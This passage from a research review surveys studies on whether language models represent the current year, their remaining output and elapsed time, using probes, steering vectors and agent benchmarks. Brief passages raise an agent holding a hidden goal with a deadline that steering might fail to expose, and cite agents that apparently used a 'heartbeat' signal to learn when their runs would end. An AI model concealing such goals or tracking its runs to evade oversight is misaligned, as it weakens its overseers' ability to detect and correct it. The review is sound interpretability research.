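The model given the system prompts in the table had seen such prompts in fine-tuning. Across all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, it stated the target year exactly in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs implied the target year in only six cases (1.7%). The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must fall in that range, and some may be coincidence. A model that had not seen such prompts in fine-tuning stated the right year 50.7% of the time.

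Fine-tuning on shifted years brought the associative year closer to the target for 2041 and 2058, within one and eight years respectively, but the rest of the tense curve was poor. The associative year is only the first point at which the two tenses cross. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored each model's tenses by cross-entropy, a penalty that is zero when the model puts every year before the target in the past tense and every later year in the present or future. The two models scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than the roughly 0.69 (with natural logarithms) that a model would score by giving both tenses equal probability for every year. The models with edited tense links scored 0.10 or less.

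Editing the tense links works, but the training sentences for the edit had the form "In 1995 he", which is similar to the test prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the edited model acts as if the current year had changed in other tasks, such as calculating someone's age.

The researchers then tried system prompts on larger and newer models. Each figure is the percentage of the 351 target years that a model matched exactly.

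| Model | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 53.3 |

There is no steady trend with model size. Either the stated year or the associative year can match the target without the other, and Gemma-3-4B matched it more often with its verbs than with its stated answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to shift the associative year across model families. That is too strong for Qwen3.5-27B, which always stated the target year and also matched it with its verbs for just over half of the targets. Counting only exact matches also hides near misses. It seems safer to say that no method they tried moves both years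 reliably, and that the effect of a prompt depends heavily on the model.

### Steering answers towards a year

Steering experiments have mostly tried to make a model answer with facts from a particular year, without measuring either of these two years. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) used questions such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Japan?". Llama-2-7B, whose training data runs to September 2022, answered Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. After steering towards 2022, it correctly answered Fumio Kishida.

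The steering vector was the model's activations for the text "2022" at a given layer. These were multiplied by 4 and added at the start of the question, at the same layer. Another version also subtracted twice the activations for the word "recent". The experiments covered single layers and runs of layers, with smaller multipliers for the runs.

They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer with the share of the right answer's words that the model gave. A perfect score is 100. On questions about heads of government in some 175 countries, Llama-2-13B scored as follows:

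| Target year | "Current" in the question | Year in the question | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| 2015 | 32.1 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| 2020 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 67.9 |

Steering did better than stating the year, which is surprising because the vector is made from little more than the year itself. Part of the advantage comes from selection, because the last column reports the best result from many layers and vectors for each target year. On a broader set of 9,000 questions, with settings based on smaller experiments, the gains were much smaller. For 2022, Llama-2-70B scored 13.0 with "current" in the question, 16.0 with the year stated, 17.7 with a light form of fine-tuning and 19.1 with steering. F1 scores are also inflated on some of these questions, because when the right answer is a year, any other year in this century gets about half marks.

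In the 7B and 13B models, steering worked between layers 4 and 14. At later layers, the models gave the same answers as without steering. Modell's edits to release dates lost their effect at a similar depth in Llama-2-7B.

In a follow-up, *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for smaller units that represent the year. A transcoder is a network that approximates one of the model's feedforward networks using many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found 31 features that were active on the year in every question they studied, and about 40 more for each year from 2020 to 2024.

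Suppressing the 31 general features, by reversing the sign of their activations and doubling them, lowered the F1 score for giving the 2020 answer from 0.908 to 0.381 on questions that named 2020 (this paper uses a scale from 0 to 1). The same change to 31 arbitrary features lowered it only to 0.736. With the general features suppressed, many of the model's answers fitted neither the question that named 2020 nor the version that named no year, so the model did not simply fall back on the answers it gives when no year is named.

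Adding a year was harder. The researchers multiplied the features for one year by about five while the model answered questions about the "current" state of things. For 2020, this raised the score from 0.071 to 0.177, compared with 0.351 when the question named the year. Across the five years, steering closed 18% to 59% of the gap between the unsteered score and the score with the year named. The paper's text reports probability shifts of 0.002 to 0.011, but its table implies shifts of zero to 0.136.

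Govindan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak effect. They added the year at almost every token, which may have muddled the signal. They also left "current" and similar words in the question, so the model had two conflicting cues. Finally, they did not change attention, which controls where information about the year goes. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) gives some support to the last explanation, because strengthening particular attention heads changed a model's answers about specific years.

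A vector that improves a model's results on text from another period may do so without changing the model's sense of the date. In *TARDIS*, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) took small classifiers trained on text from an older period, subtracted their average activation on older texts from their average on newer texts, and added the difference to their activations. Accuracy improved by up to 19.2%. But when the classifiers had to identify which newspaper had published an article, pushing the activations back towards the older period helped most. In controlled tests, pushing towards the newer period helped when the proportions of the correct answers had changed, and pushing back helped when the vocabulary had changed. So the vector captured anything that differed between the two sets of texts, including their topics and how often each answer was correct.

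*Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a model asked to forecast as of a past date uses facts from after that date. Strengthening certain "time-awareness" features made this error less likely. Some other features also reduced it, but apparently by making the model confused about time.

### Steering towards a historical era

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to move models back by centuries. They divided English and Chinese history into periods known as Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern. For English, Old means 450 to 1150. They told a model to answer as someone living in a given period, gave it the same 15 tasks each time, such as describing a spring morning, and averaged its activations. Subtracting the Modern average gave a vector v for each older period. They then steered with

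h′ = h + λ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

where λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The push is thus always a fixed fraction, 5% to 15%, of the length of the activation.

Other variants of the method mixed in averages over genuine historical texts, or fitted a smooth curve through the period vectors to steer to points between the periods. The tests used versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Steering changed the writing a lot. Asked how to live a good life, a model steered to the Early Modern period began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". The effect on knowledge was less clear. An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as inventions or philosophers and measured the share that came from after the target period. With the best method for each model, this leakage was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-14B (with a standard deviation of 0.32 between samples) and 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest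 vector worked best for Llama and Gemma, while the curve fitted to mixed averages worked best for the base version of Qwen. The published tables don't include results without steering, so they don't show how much any method reduced leakage.

Much of what these vectors encode may be style. An and colleagues collected sentences with the same meaning written in the language of each period, found the main directions along which the sentences' activations differed, and removed those directions from the vectors. Leakage then rose for Llama and Gemma under all four methods, although the increases were small compared with the spread. For the base version of Qwen, it fell slightly under three of the four. An and colleagues acknowledge that current models' representation of time is entangled with their representation of style.

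Steering across languages shows the same problem. Adding a vector for Old English while the model worked on a request in Chinese made it reply in Old English. A vector that carried only a date should have produced ancient Chinese, or at least Chinese.

### Checking which year has moved

None of these studies reports either of van Adrichem and colleagues' two measures after steering. A vector that makes a model name the prime minister of 2022 might leave its stated year and its tenses unchanged. Anyone who claims to have steered the date should therefore say which of the two years they targeted, and measure both before and after steering.

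A change of tense doesn't by itself show that a model's belief about the year has changed, because researchers can steer tense directly. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used labelled sentences to find a direction for each tense, then added it at every generation step. When the model was free to write any sentence, steering produced the chosen tense in 94% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, not counting garbled outputs. When the model had to repeat a given sentence or change its tense, the best result was 73%.

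Running the tense task with many different years in the prompt would show whether steering changes the model's sense of the present or only promotes the past tense. Suppose a model's verbs imply a present of 2023, and steering moves that to 2033. The verb after "In 2028 there" should change to the past tense, while the verb for 1960 stays in the past tense and the verb for 2050 stays in the future tense. A vector that only promotes the past tense would push the verb for 2050 into the past tense as well.

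The year the model states needs a separate test, with several differently worded questions and no date elsewhere in the prompt. If the prompt contains a date, the model may copy it, which would hide any effect of the steering.

These checks matter most when steering appears to have no effect. Suppose an agent has learned a goal that expires at the end of 2027, and a researcher steers it towards 2028 but sees no change in its choices. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the goal has no deadline. The steering may have changed only the model's verb tenses, while the agent still calculated its remaining time from the year it would state if asked.

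## Do models represent how much of their own output remains?

For tasks that take minutes, where knowing the year doesn't help a model judge its progress, researchers have mostly studied how much text the model still has to write. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to read this quantity from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The target is the remaining length r = T − t, where t is the number of tokens generated so far and T is the total, including the special token that ends the response. Suppose a model answers a question with "It is Paris", at one token per word. With the end token, T is 4, so r is 3 after "It", 2 after "is", 1 after "Paris" and 0 after the end token.

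They trained two linear probes. The Completion Length Probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts T. The Remaining Count Probe reads the activations at each token of the response and predicts r. Both use the activations from every layer at once, more than 130,000 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B.

Two simpler predictors serve as comparisons. The constant-median baseline always guesses the same number, the median. The exact countdown starts from the Completion Length Probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token produced, so it never corrects a bad first estimate. Here is how they might do on the four-token answer, with invented numbers and a first estimate of 5:

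| After | True r | Constant guess | Countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| "is" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| "Paris" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| End token | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The next table shows the real results as fractions of the constant-median baseline's error. The countdown's result is before the slash and the Remaining Count Probe's is after it. The datasets are GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), OpenThoughts (problems that need long reasoning) and TriviaQA (short factual questions).

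| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.82 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.74 | not run |

The probe beat the countdown in 10 of the 14 cases, so the activations usually contain a revised estimate as well as the original one. But the revision often adds little accuracy. For Llama on GSM8K, the countdown removes 37% of the baseline's error, and the probe removes 48%.

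The errors are also large in absolute terms. Llama's answers to GSM8K average about 227 tokens, and the probe is off by about 35 tokens. For Olmo, the error is 81 tokens on GSM8K, 135 on MMLU-Pro and 178 on OpenThoughts.

Shuffling the labels across responses ruined the probe's accuracy, as the first section described. Merzouk and colleagues also shuffled the labels only within each response, which lets a probe learn how long a response is but not how far through it the model is. The probe's error was then 67.6 tokens, close to the baseline's 70.2. So the probe's advantage over the baseline comes from tracking position within a response.

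### The estimate before the first word

At the end of a GSM8K prompt, before Llama has written anything, the Completion Length Probe predicts the response's length with an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a constant guess. The question's text alone gives some of this information. A regression that uses only the prompt's length and words, without activations, has an average error of 50.5 tokens, so it achieves half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

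No probe could predict the length perfectly, because the model picks tokens partly at random, so the same question gets answers of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and predicted each one's length from the median of the other nine, which gave an error of 34.8 tokens. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and this practical limit, and the regression on the prompt's words closes 34%.

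Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, seem to have a similar estimate. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations just before the reasoning starts. On MATH problems, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was above 0.8 in models of several sizes.

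In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disagree. They tested 12 kinds of task and found no reliable estimate of total length early in the reasoning. They suspect that apparent successes come from input length. The comparison with the prompt's words supports part of this objection, but it leaves half of the probe's improvement on GSM8K unexplained. The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. MATH has five difficulty levels, and harder problems get longer reasoning, so a probe can do well there by recognising hard problems.

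A good length estimate doesn't mean the model has planned what it will write. Xu and colleagues gave models a string of digits and asked whether one digit appears an even or odd number of times. The accuracy of their probe for the final answer was near chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90%. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether linear probes could predict the exact token a given distance ahead in general text. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

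Probes predict the length of a model's response better than the model does when asked. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as probes, which predicted response lengths well from the activations at the end of the prompt. When they asked the language models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

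### From one task to another

Merzouk and colleagues also used two artificial tasks, in which a model counts up from 0 to a given number or down from that number to 0, so the prompt fixes the length of the response. When the model counts down, the last number it wrote nearly determines how much is left, and the probe for Llama had 4% of the baseline's error.

Merzouk and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets, comparing it with a baseline that always guessed the new dataset's median. Across the three models, probes trained on counting did worse than the baseline on ordinary text in all 22 tests. Probes trained on ordinary text beat the baseline on counting in 10 of 18 tests. They suggest that a probe trained on counting can rely on any direction that tracks the number in the prompt, while ordinary text requires a direction that works for many kinds of prompt.

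Probes also transferred unevenly between ordinary datasets. In all three models, a probe trained on the long reasoning in OpenThoughts did worse than the constant guess on grade-school maths. To estimate how much output an agent has left, researchers would probably have to train the probe on the kind of task the agent is doing.

### The jump at "Wait"

Models sometimes interrupt their reasoning with the word "Wait" and then revise it. If the probe tracks how much work is left, its reading should rise at that point. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 such tokens in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems. The reading rose at 95% of them, by an average of 72.8 tokens. At 5,500 control tokens, matched for position and for the probe's accuracy on the response, it fell by an average of 0.7, whereas a perfect probe's reading would fall by 1 at every token.

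The probe may be responding to the word "Wait" itself. In the text used to train the probe, "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of further reasoning, so the probe could learn to raise its estimate whenever the word appears, even if the model doesn't represent more work ahead. Also, 53 of the 55 cases come from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate. In the published example, the model has 802 tokens left when it writes "Wait", and the probe's estimate rises from 71 to 277. Checking whether the jump is larger when more text follows would help separate the two explanations.

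The same ambiguity affects a finding in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025). The paper's linear probe estimates the fraction of its reasoning that a model has completed, and this estimate often drops when the model starts to check its work by another method.

### Progress through long reasoning

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, also studied the completed fraction. They divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The probes trained only on chains of up to 16,000 tokens, and these are the results from the middle layers:

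| Model | Chains up to 16,000 tokens | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

On longer chains, the probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B is barely better than guessing. This matters for agents, whose tasks can run much longer than anything in the probe's training data.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their labels partly reflect token position. Each label is a token's position divided by the length of the chain, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting the position and assuming a typical length. When they tested this on Qwen3-0.6B's answers to maths benchmarks, dividing the position by the benchmark's average length gave an error of 23.7 percentage points, compared with 19.2 for the best of six probes. The activations apparently contain a little information beyond position.

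Randomness in the model's output accounts for only part of the error. When each model continued the same partial reasoning eight times, the fraction already completed varied between continuations by only 2.7 percentage points on average in Qwen3-4B. When this model was trained to report its own progress as it reasoned, its reports on maths problems were still off by 16.1 points.

Information about how much a model has done is easier to find than information about how much remains. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had Llama-3.1-8B solve maths problems in numbered steps and trained probes to identify which step was about to begin. The probes were more than 99% accurate for the first step. They also worked on answers that did not mark their steps with the word "Step", with accuracy above 84% at the best layer for each step. But the model can attend to the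 completed steps in the text, whereas it has to predict how many are still to come.

### Making a response longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the Remaining Count Probe's direction while it answered 1,319 GSM8K problems. Without steering, responses averaged 227 tokens. With steering at layer 24 of 32, the average rose steadily from 155 tokens at a strength of −8 to 283 at +8. For a typical problem, the response was 35% shorter at −8 and 21% longer at +8 than without steering. The researchers chose this layer and range after seeing the results. At layer 8, a strength of +4 shortened responses instead of lengthening them, and at layer 16 the same strength made 67% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit.

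They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. As a rough check on quality, they measured the probability the unsteered model assigned to the steered text. At layer 24, the typical probability of a token stayed at 73% or more over this range, compared with 84% without steering.

Eisenstadt and colleagues steered two reasoning models towards representing a larger fraction of their reasoning as complete, which shortened the reasoning, and counted correct answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model's correct answers to MATH problems rose from 36 to 100, mostly because more answers finished within the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, they rose only from 278 to 284, and the smaller model's fell from 112 to 102. When the prompt already asked for concise reasoning and the limit was 1,024 tokens, steering raised the larger model's correct answers from 211 to 256,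 but also its wrong answers from 3 to 34.

They conclude that the progress direction is an active control signal in the model's computation. The experiment can't show this, because they changed the activations after the last attention layer. Apart from a possible rescaling, the model turns these final activations directly into scores for the next token:

U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

Here U is the table of output weights, θ is the progress direction and α is the strength. The added term αUθ is the same at every step, so steering gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. If "Wait" gets a penalty, the reasoning will tend to be shorter even if no part of the model uses an estimate of progress.

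Sheng and colleagues steered at earlier layers, using a vector that points from the average activation for easy questions to the average for harder ones. Adding the vector lengthened the reasoning and subtracting it shortened it, by changing the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. The final answer stayed about as long as before. Shorter reasoning generally lowered accuracy, while adding a moderate amount of the vector raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition from 63.75% to 67.5%. Because the vector comes from differences in difficulty, adding it may make the model treat the question as harder without changing how much it expects to write for a question of given difficulty.

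Steering with a vector for nearness to the answer also changes how long a model reasons. Sun and colleagues computed the vector by averaging the difference between activations just before the final answer and activations just before each earlier step. Steering along it shortened the reasoning, and steering against it lengthened the reasoning. At small strengths, accuracy changed by around 1%. At about twice that strength, the model started to repeat steps in a loop, which made the output longer without adding reasoning.

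The best evidence that models use information about their remaining output when nobody steers them comes from Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. They found that activations follow a spiral that makes one full turn over a chain of reasoning. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for the spiral made responses significantly longer, which is expected if the model needs the spiral to determine when to stop. However, the same directions also seem to encode numbers, because replacing the natural spiral with an artificial one made the reasoning collapse. Responses may have become longer partly because disabling the heads impaired the model's arithmetic.

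Steering with vectors for remaining tokens, difficulty or nearness to the answer can change a response's length, so a change in length is weak evidence that steering has changed the model's estimate of how much it has left to write.

### Progress in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills in some of them at each step, not necessarily in order, until none is left. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Neither receives the step number as an input. They measured progress as

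τ = 1 − m/L

where L is the number of positions in the response and m is the number still blank. If a response has 64 positions and 16 are blank, τ is 0.75.

Small neural networks could estimate τ from the activations of a single token, with an R² above 0.5 at every layer of LLaDA and similar results in Dream. To steer the models, Rulli and colleagues sorted activations into 100 groups by progress and averaged each group. During generation, they subtracted the average for the current stage and added the average for another:

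h′ = h − μ_current + μ_target

At layer 29 of LLaDA's 32, steering towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions for the blanks, and steering towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random vectors of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predicted probabilities only about half as much. The steering experiment on Llama's remaining length lacks this control. Almost all of the variation between the averages lies in two dimensions, and steering within those two had the same effect as using the full vector.

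Steering at early layers had little effect. After a change at layer 6, the probes' readings returned almost to normal by the last layers, unless the target was extreme. The blanks were still in the input, so the later layers could presumably work out the progress again. An agent steered at an early layer might recover the true date from its prompt in the same way.

The clock in these models differs from an estimate of r because the model can in effect count the blanks in the current text, and the number of positions is fixed before it starts. A model that writes from left to right instead has to forecast where it will stop. Rulli and colleagues measured only probabilities and did not examine which words changed.

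### Where remaining length and remaining time part

Remaining length is a reasonable proxy for remaining time when a model does nothing but write. If it produces s tokens per second and spends w seconds waiting for other systems, the time until it finishes is

r/s + w

A model with 600 tokens left to write needs 12 seconds to finish if it generates 50 tokens per second and never has to wait. If it also has to run a test that takes an hour, it needs an hour and 12 seconds, but r, the number of tokens left, increases only by the few tokens needed to start the test.

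For an agent, r usually covers only a small part of the task. Many agents end a response whenever they call a tool and begin another when the result arrives, so r falls to zero at every call, even if days of work are left. An agent that hands work to 20 others may write one short message and wait until the evening, so its own remaining output is a poor guide to how long the task will take.

A length limit may also cut off a response before the model has finished. Merzouk and colleagues left out every response that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, because its full length was unknown. In the test data for Llama, this removed 0.45% of responses for GSM8K and 31% for OpenThoughts. Their results therefore don't show whether a model can tell that it is about to reach its token limit.

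Most importantly, a goal with a deadline depends on how much time the model has, which can be much more or much less than the time it needs. For example, a model choosing between one coin now and three coins in five minutes can write either answer in ten tokens, so r is the same for both. Steering r might make the model write a longer justification for the same choice.

A model's remaining output is most like remaining time if the model has learned a token limit, for instance because every training episode stopped after 4,000 tokens. To find that limit in the activations, researchers would have to train a probe to predict the number of tokens left before the cutoff. Existing probes instead predict when the model will stop by itself.

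## Do agents know how much clock time they have left?

A language model has no internal clock, so an agent that has to finish by noon must work out the time from its text. Counting the tokens it has produced is not enough, because speed varies with the setup. For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over a network and 20 seconds on a home computer (Garikaparthi, 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*).

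Timestamps are the most helpful clue to how long an agent has been running. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues in every agent transcript they examined, such as log entries with times or reports of how long a command took. Transcript length is a rougher guide. In one of their preliminary studies, the correlation between the number of visible events in a transcript and running time was 0.91 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 0.52 for Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

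A model also has general knowledge of how long tasks take, which can mislead it about its own speed. Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 which of two tasks would take it longer, using 11 pairs in which the task with the harder label was quicker. GPT-5 was right about only two pairs. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and three other models scored close to chance, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 judges duration by difficulty.

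A probe for elapsed time could succeed by picking up any of these cues, much as a probe for remaining length can do fairly well by detecting position. A researcher could tell them apart by including runs with waits of different lengths, because a wait adds minutes but almost no text.

Even when the time is in the text, a model may make little use of it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user asks about it again later. A stock price soon needs checking again, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. They scored each model on how well its decisions to look again or answer directly matched human annotators' preferences, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none scored above 65% even with a timestamp on every message.

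### Predicting, controlling and recalling a runtime

AgentTime, a benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, tests three agents on 222 tasks, including coding, office work and exam questions. The agents are Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The table gives typical errors as factors, so an error of 2× means a figure about twice or half the correct value.

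| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own runtime | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Working for a requested time | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Recalling its runtime, with time cues | about 1.4× | 1.07× | about 1.0× |
| Recalling its runtime, without time cues | about 2.6× | 5.38× | about 2.6× |

The researchers asked each agent to predict how long it would take to do a task, then timed a separate run with no time limit. Most predictions were too long. The median prediction was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median runtime was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

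To test whether agents can control how long they work, the researchers added an instruction to work on the task for a full specified period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable only 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. The researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a subset of tasks. Most of the gap remained, so it comes mainly from the models rather than the software running them.

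Astra was much better at working for a set time than at predicting its runtime. The agents could check a clock as they worked, and a model can keep to a time limit by subtracting clock times, without any internal sense of duration. The result can depend heavily on when the model checks the clock. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before its first check. It then started to pace itself and answered after 15 minutes. A probe applied during those ten minutes might have found no estimate of elapsed time.

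An agent can also finish on time without having used the time. The researchers classified 158 of Astra's runs from their transcripts. In 14, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. On one exam question, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds. It had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time was up. These agents were following an instruction about duration, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would consider the time left without one.

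To test recall, the researchers asked agents how long a finished run had taken. The agents were accurate when they could see the whole session, and almost as accurate when the researchers replayed its transcript to them. Their errors were much larger when the transcript had no time cues, but the missing cues may not be the only cause, because the researchers also removed the model's reasoning from those transcripts. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, where the agents' only tool was a clock, so little was left in the transcript once the reasoning was removed. Excluding those questions, the errors were 2.0× for Fable, 1.7× for Sol and 1.4× for Astra.

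Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents apparently came from internal OpenAI runs.

### Telling negotiators how much time is left

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether knowing the time left changes what agents choose. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each side had private payoffs, and some agreements were better than others for both. An agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one or walk away.

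In one condition, the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other, they also saw the time left at every turn, as in "137 seconds left". Agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations in the first condition and 32% of 300 in the second. The offers were worth about the same in both, but the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times higher when it could see the time left.

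The model could negotiate well enough when the limit was set in turns, which are easy to count in the text, instead of seconds. With five to nine turns, the agents made a deal at least 98% of the time.

Even without the countdown, an agent could also have worked out roughly how much time was left from the length of the text. Each message used up time at a simulated speaking rate of 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this rule. After 500 words, 200 seconds had passed, plus the time the model took to generate its messages.

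The countdown may have worked partly by creating pressure. In another condition, agents saw no numbers, only a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. These agents closed more deals than those shown the countdown. Agents that close a deal after seeing "20 seconds left" may therefore be reacting to the urgency of the message, without comparing 20 seconds with the time another offer would take.

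Sehgal and colleagues later ran two follow-ups. In the first, agents were shown the total time again at every turn, but not the time left. In the second, the researchers told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move, without giving them a clock. The results for the original conditions had shifted by then, so each follow-up has its own comparison runs. Each figure is the percentage of 300 negotiations that ended in a deal.

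| Model | Total time once / repeated every turn / time left shown | Total time once / told to track time / time left shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 / 68.0 | 43.3 / 55.7 / 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 / 6.7 / 23.0 | 1.7 / 35.7 / 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 / 16.3 / 28.0 | 16.3 / 14.3 / 35.3 |

Repeating the total time did much less than showing the time left, so the countdown does more than remind agents that a deadline exists. The effect of instructing agents to track time varied widely by model. The instruction helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, which suggests that this model could estimate the time from the conversation but didn't normally do so, or didn't act on the result. The deal rates alone don't show whether its estimates were accurate, and the instruction may also have added pressure. The instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers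 removed the simulated speaking time, it lowered that model's deal rates to 21%, 52% and 60% at the three time limits, compared with 95% or more without the instruction.

The effect of the countdown varied across the ten model configurations in the main experiment and was statistically significant in five. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off made deals in about 31% of negotiations whether or not it saw the time left. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never made a deal in either condition, so we can learn little about the countdown's effect from its results.

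Sehgal and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they call for studies of activations at the points where a deadline should matter. One could train a probe to predict the time left in negotiations with a countdown, then test it on negotiations without one. If the probe still worked, the agents would have the information but fail to use it. If it failed, the agents might have no running estimate, or they might hold one in a form the probe can't detect.

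### Elapsed time through a hidden channel

A countdown in the prompt changes the text the model reads as well as its estimate of the time left. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) left elapsed time out of the prompt and supplied it through the model's activations. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on how much time has passed.

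For instance, suppose a job takes 20 minutes and its deadline was 40 minutes away when the clock started. If 5 minutes have passed, 35 remain and the right action is to wait for the job. If 30 minutes have passed, only 10 remain and the agent has missed its chance. In general, with a deadline D, a required time R and an elapsed time τ, the job can still finish if

D − τ ≥ R

The prompt contains D and R, and the hidden channel supplies τ. Other questions include whether a stored result is too old to reuse.

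The channel turns τ into 31 numbers. Thirty are sines and cosines of τ divided by constants that range from two seconds to a week, which makes both small and large differences in time visible. The last is log(1 + τ). At 35 places in the network, the channel then changes the activation h to

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

α, γ and β are vectors the same length as h, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. γ and β are learned linear functions of the 31 numbers. The gates α are also learned and start at zero, so the model behaves as usual when training begins. If γ were zero, this would be ordinary steering with a vector that depends on the time.

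The researchers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained only the channel and some small additions to the weights, about 0.3% of all parameters. The results below are for new questions of the kinds used in training.

| Elapsed time the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct time, hidden channel | 93% |
| Zero, hidden channel | 55% |
| Time from another question, hidden channel | 33% |
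| Correct time in the prompt, after training on such prompts | 99% |
| Correct time in the prompt, original model | 37% |

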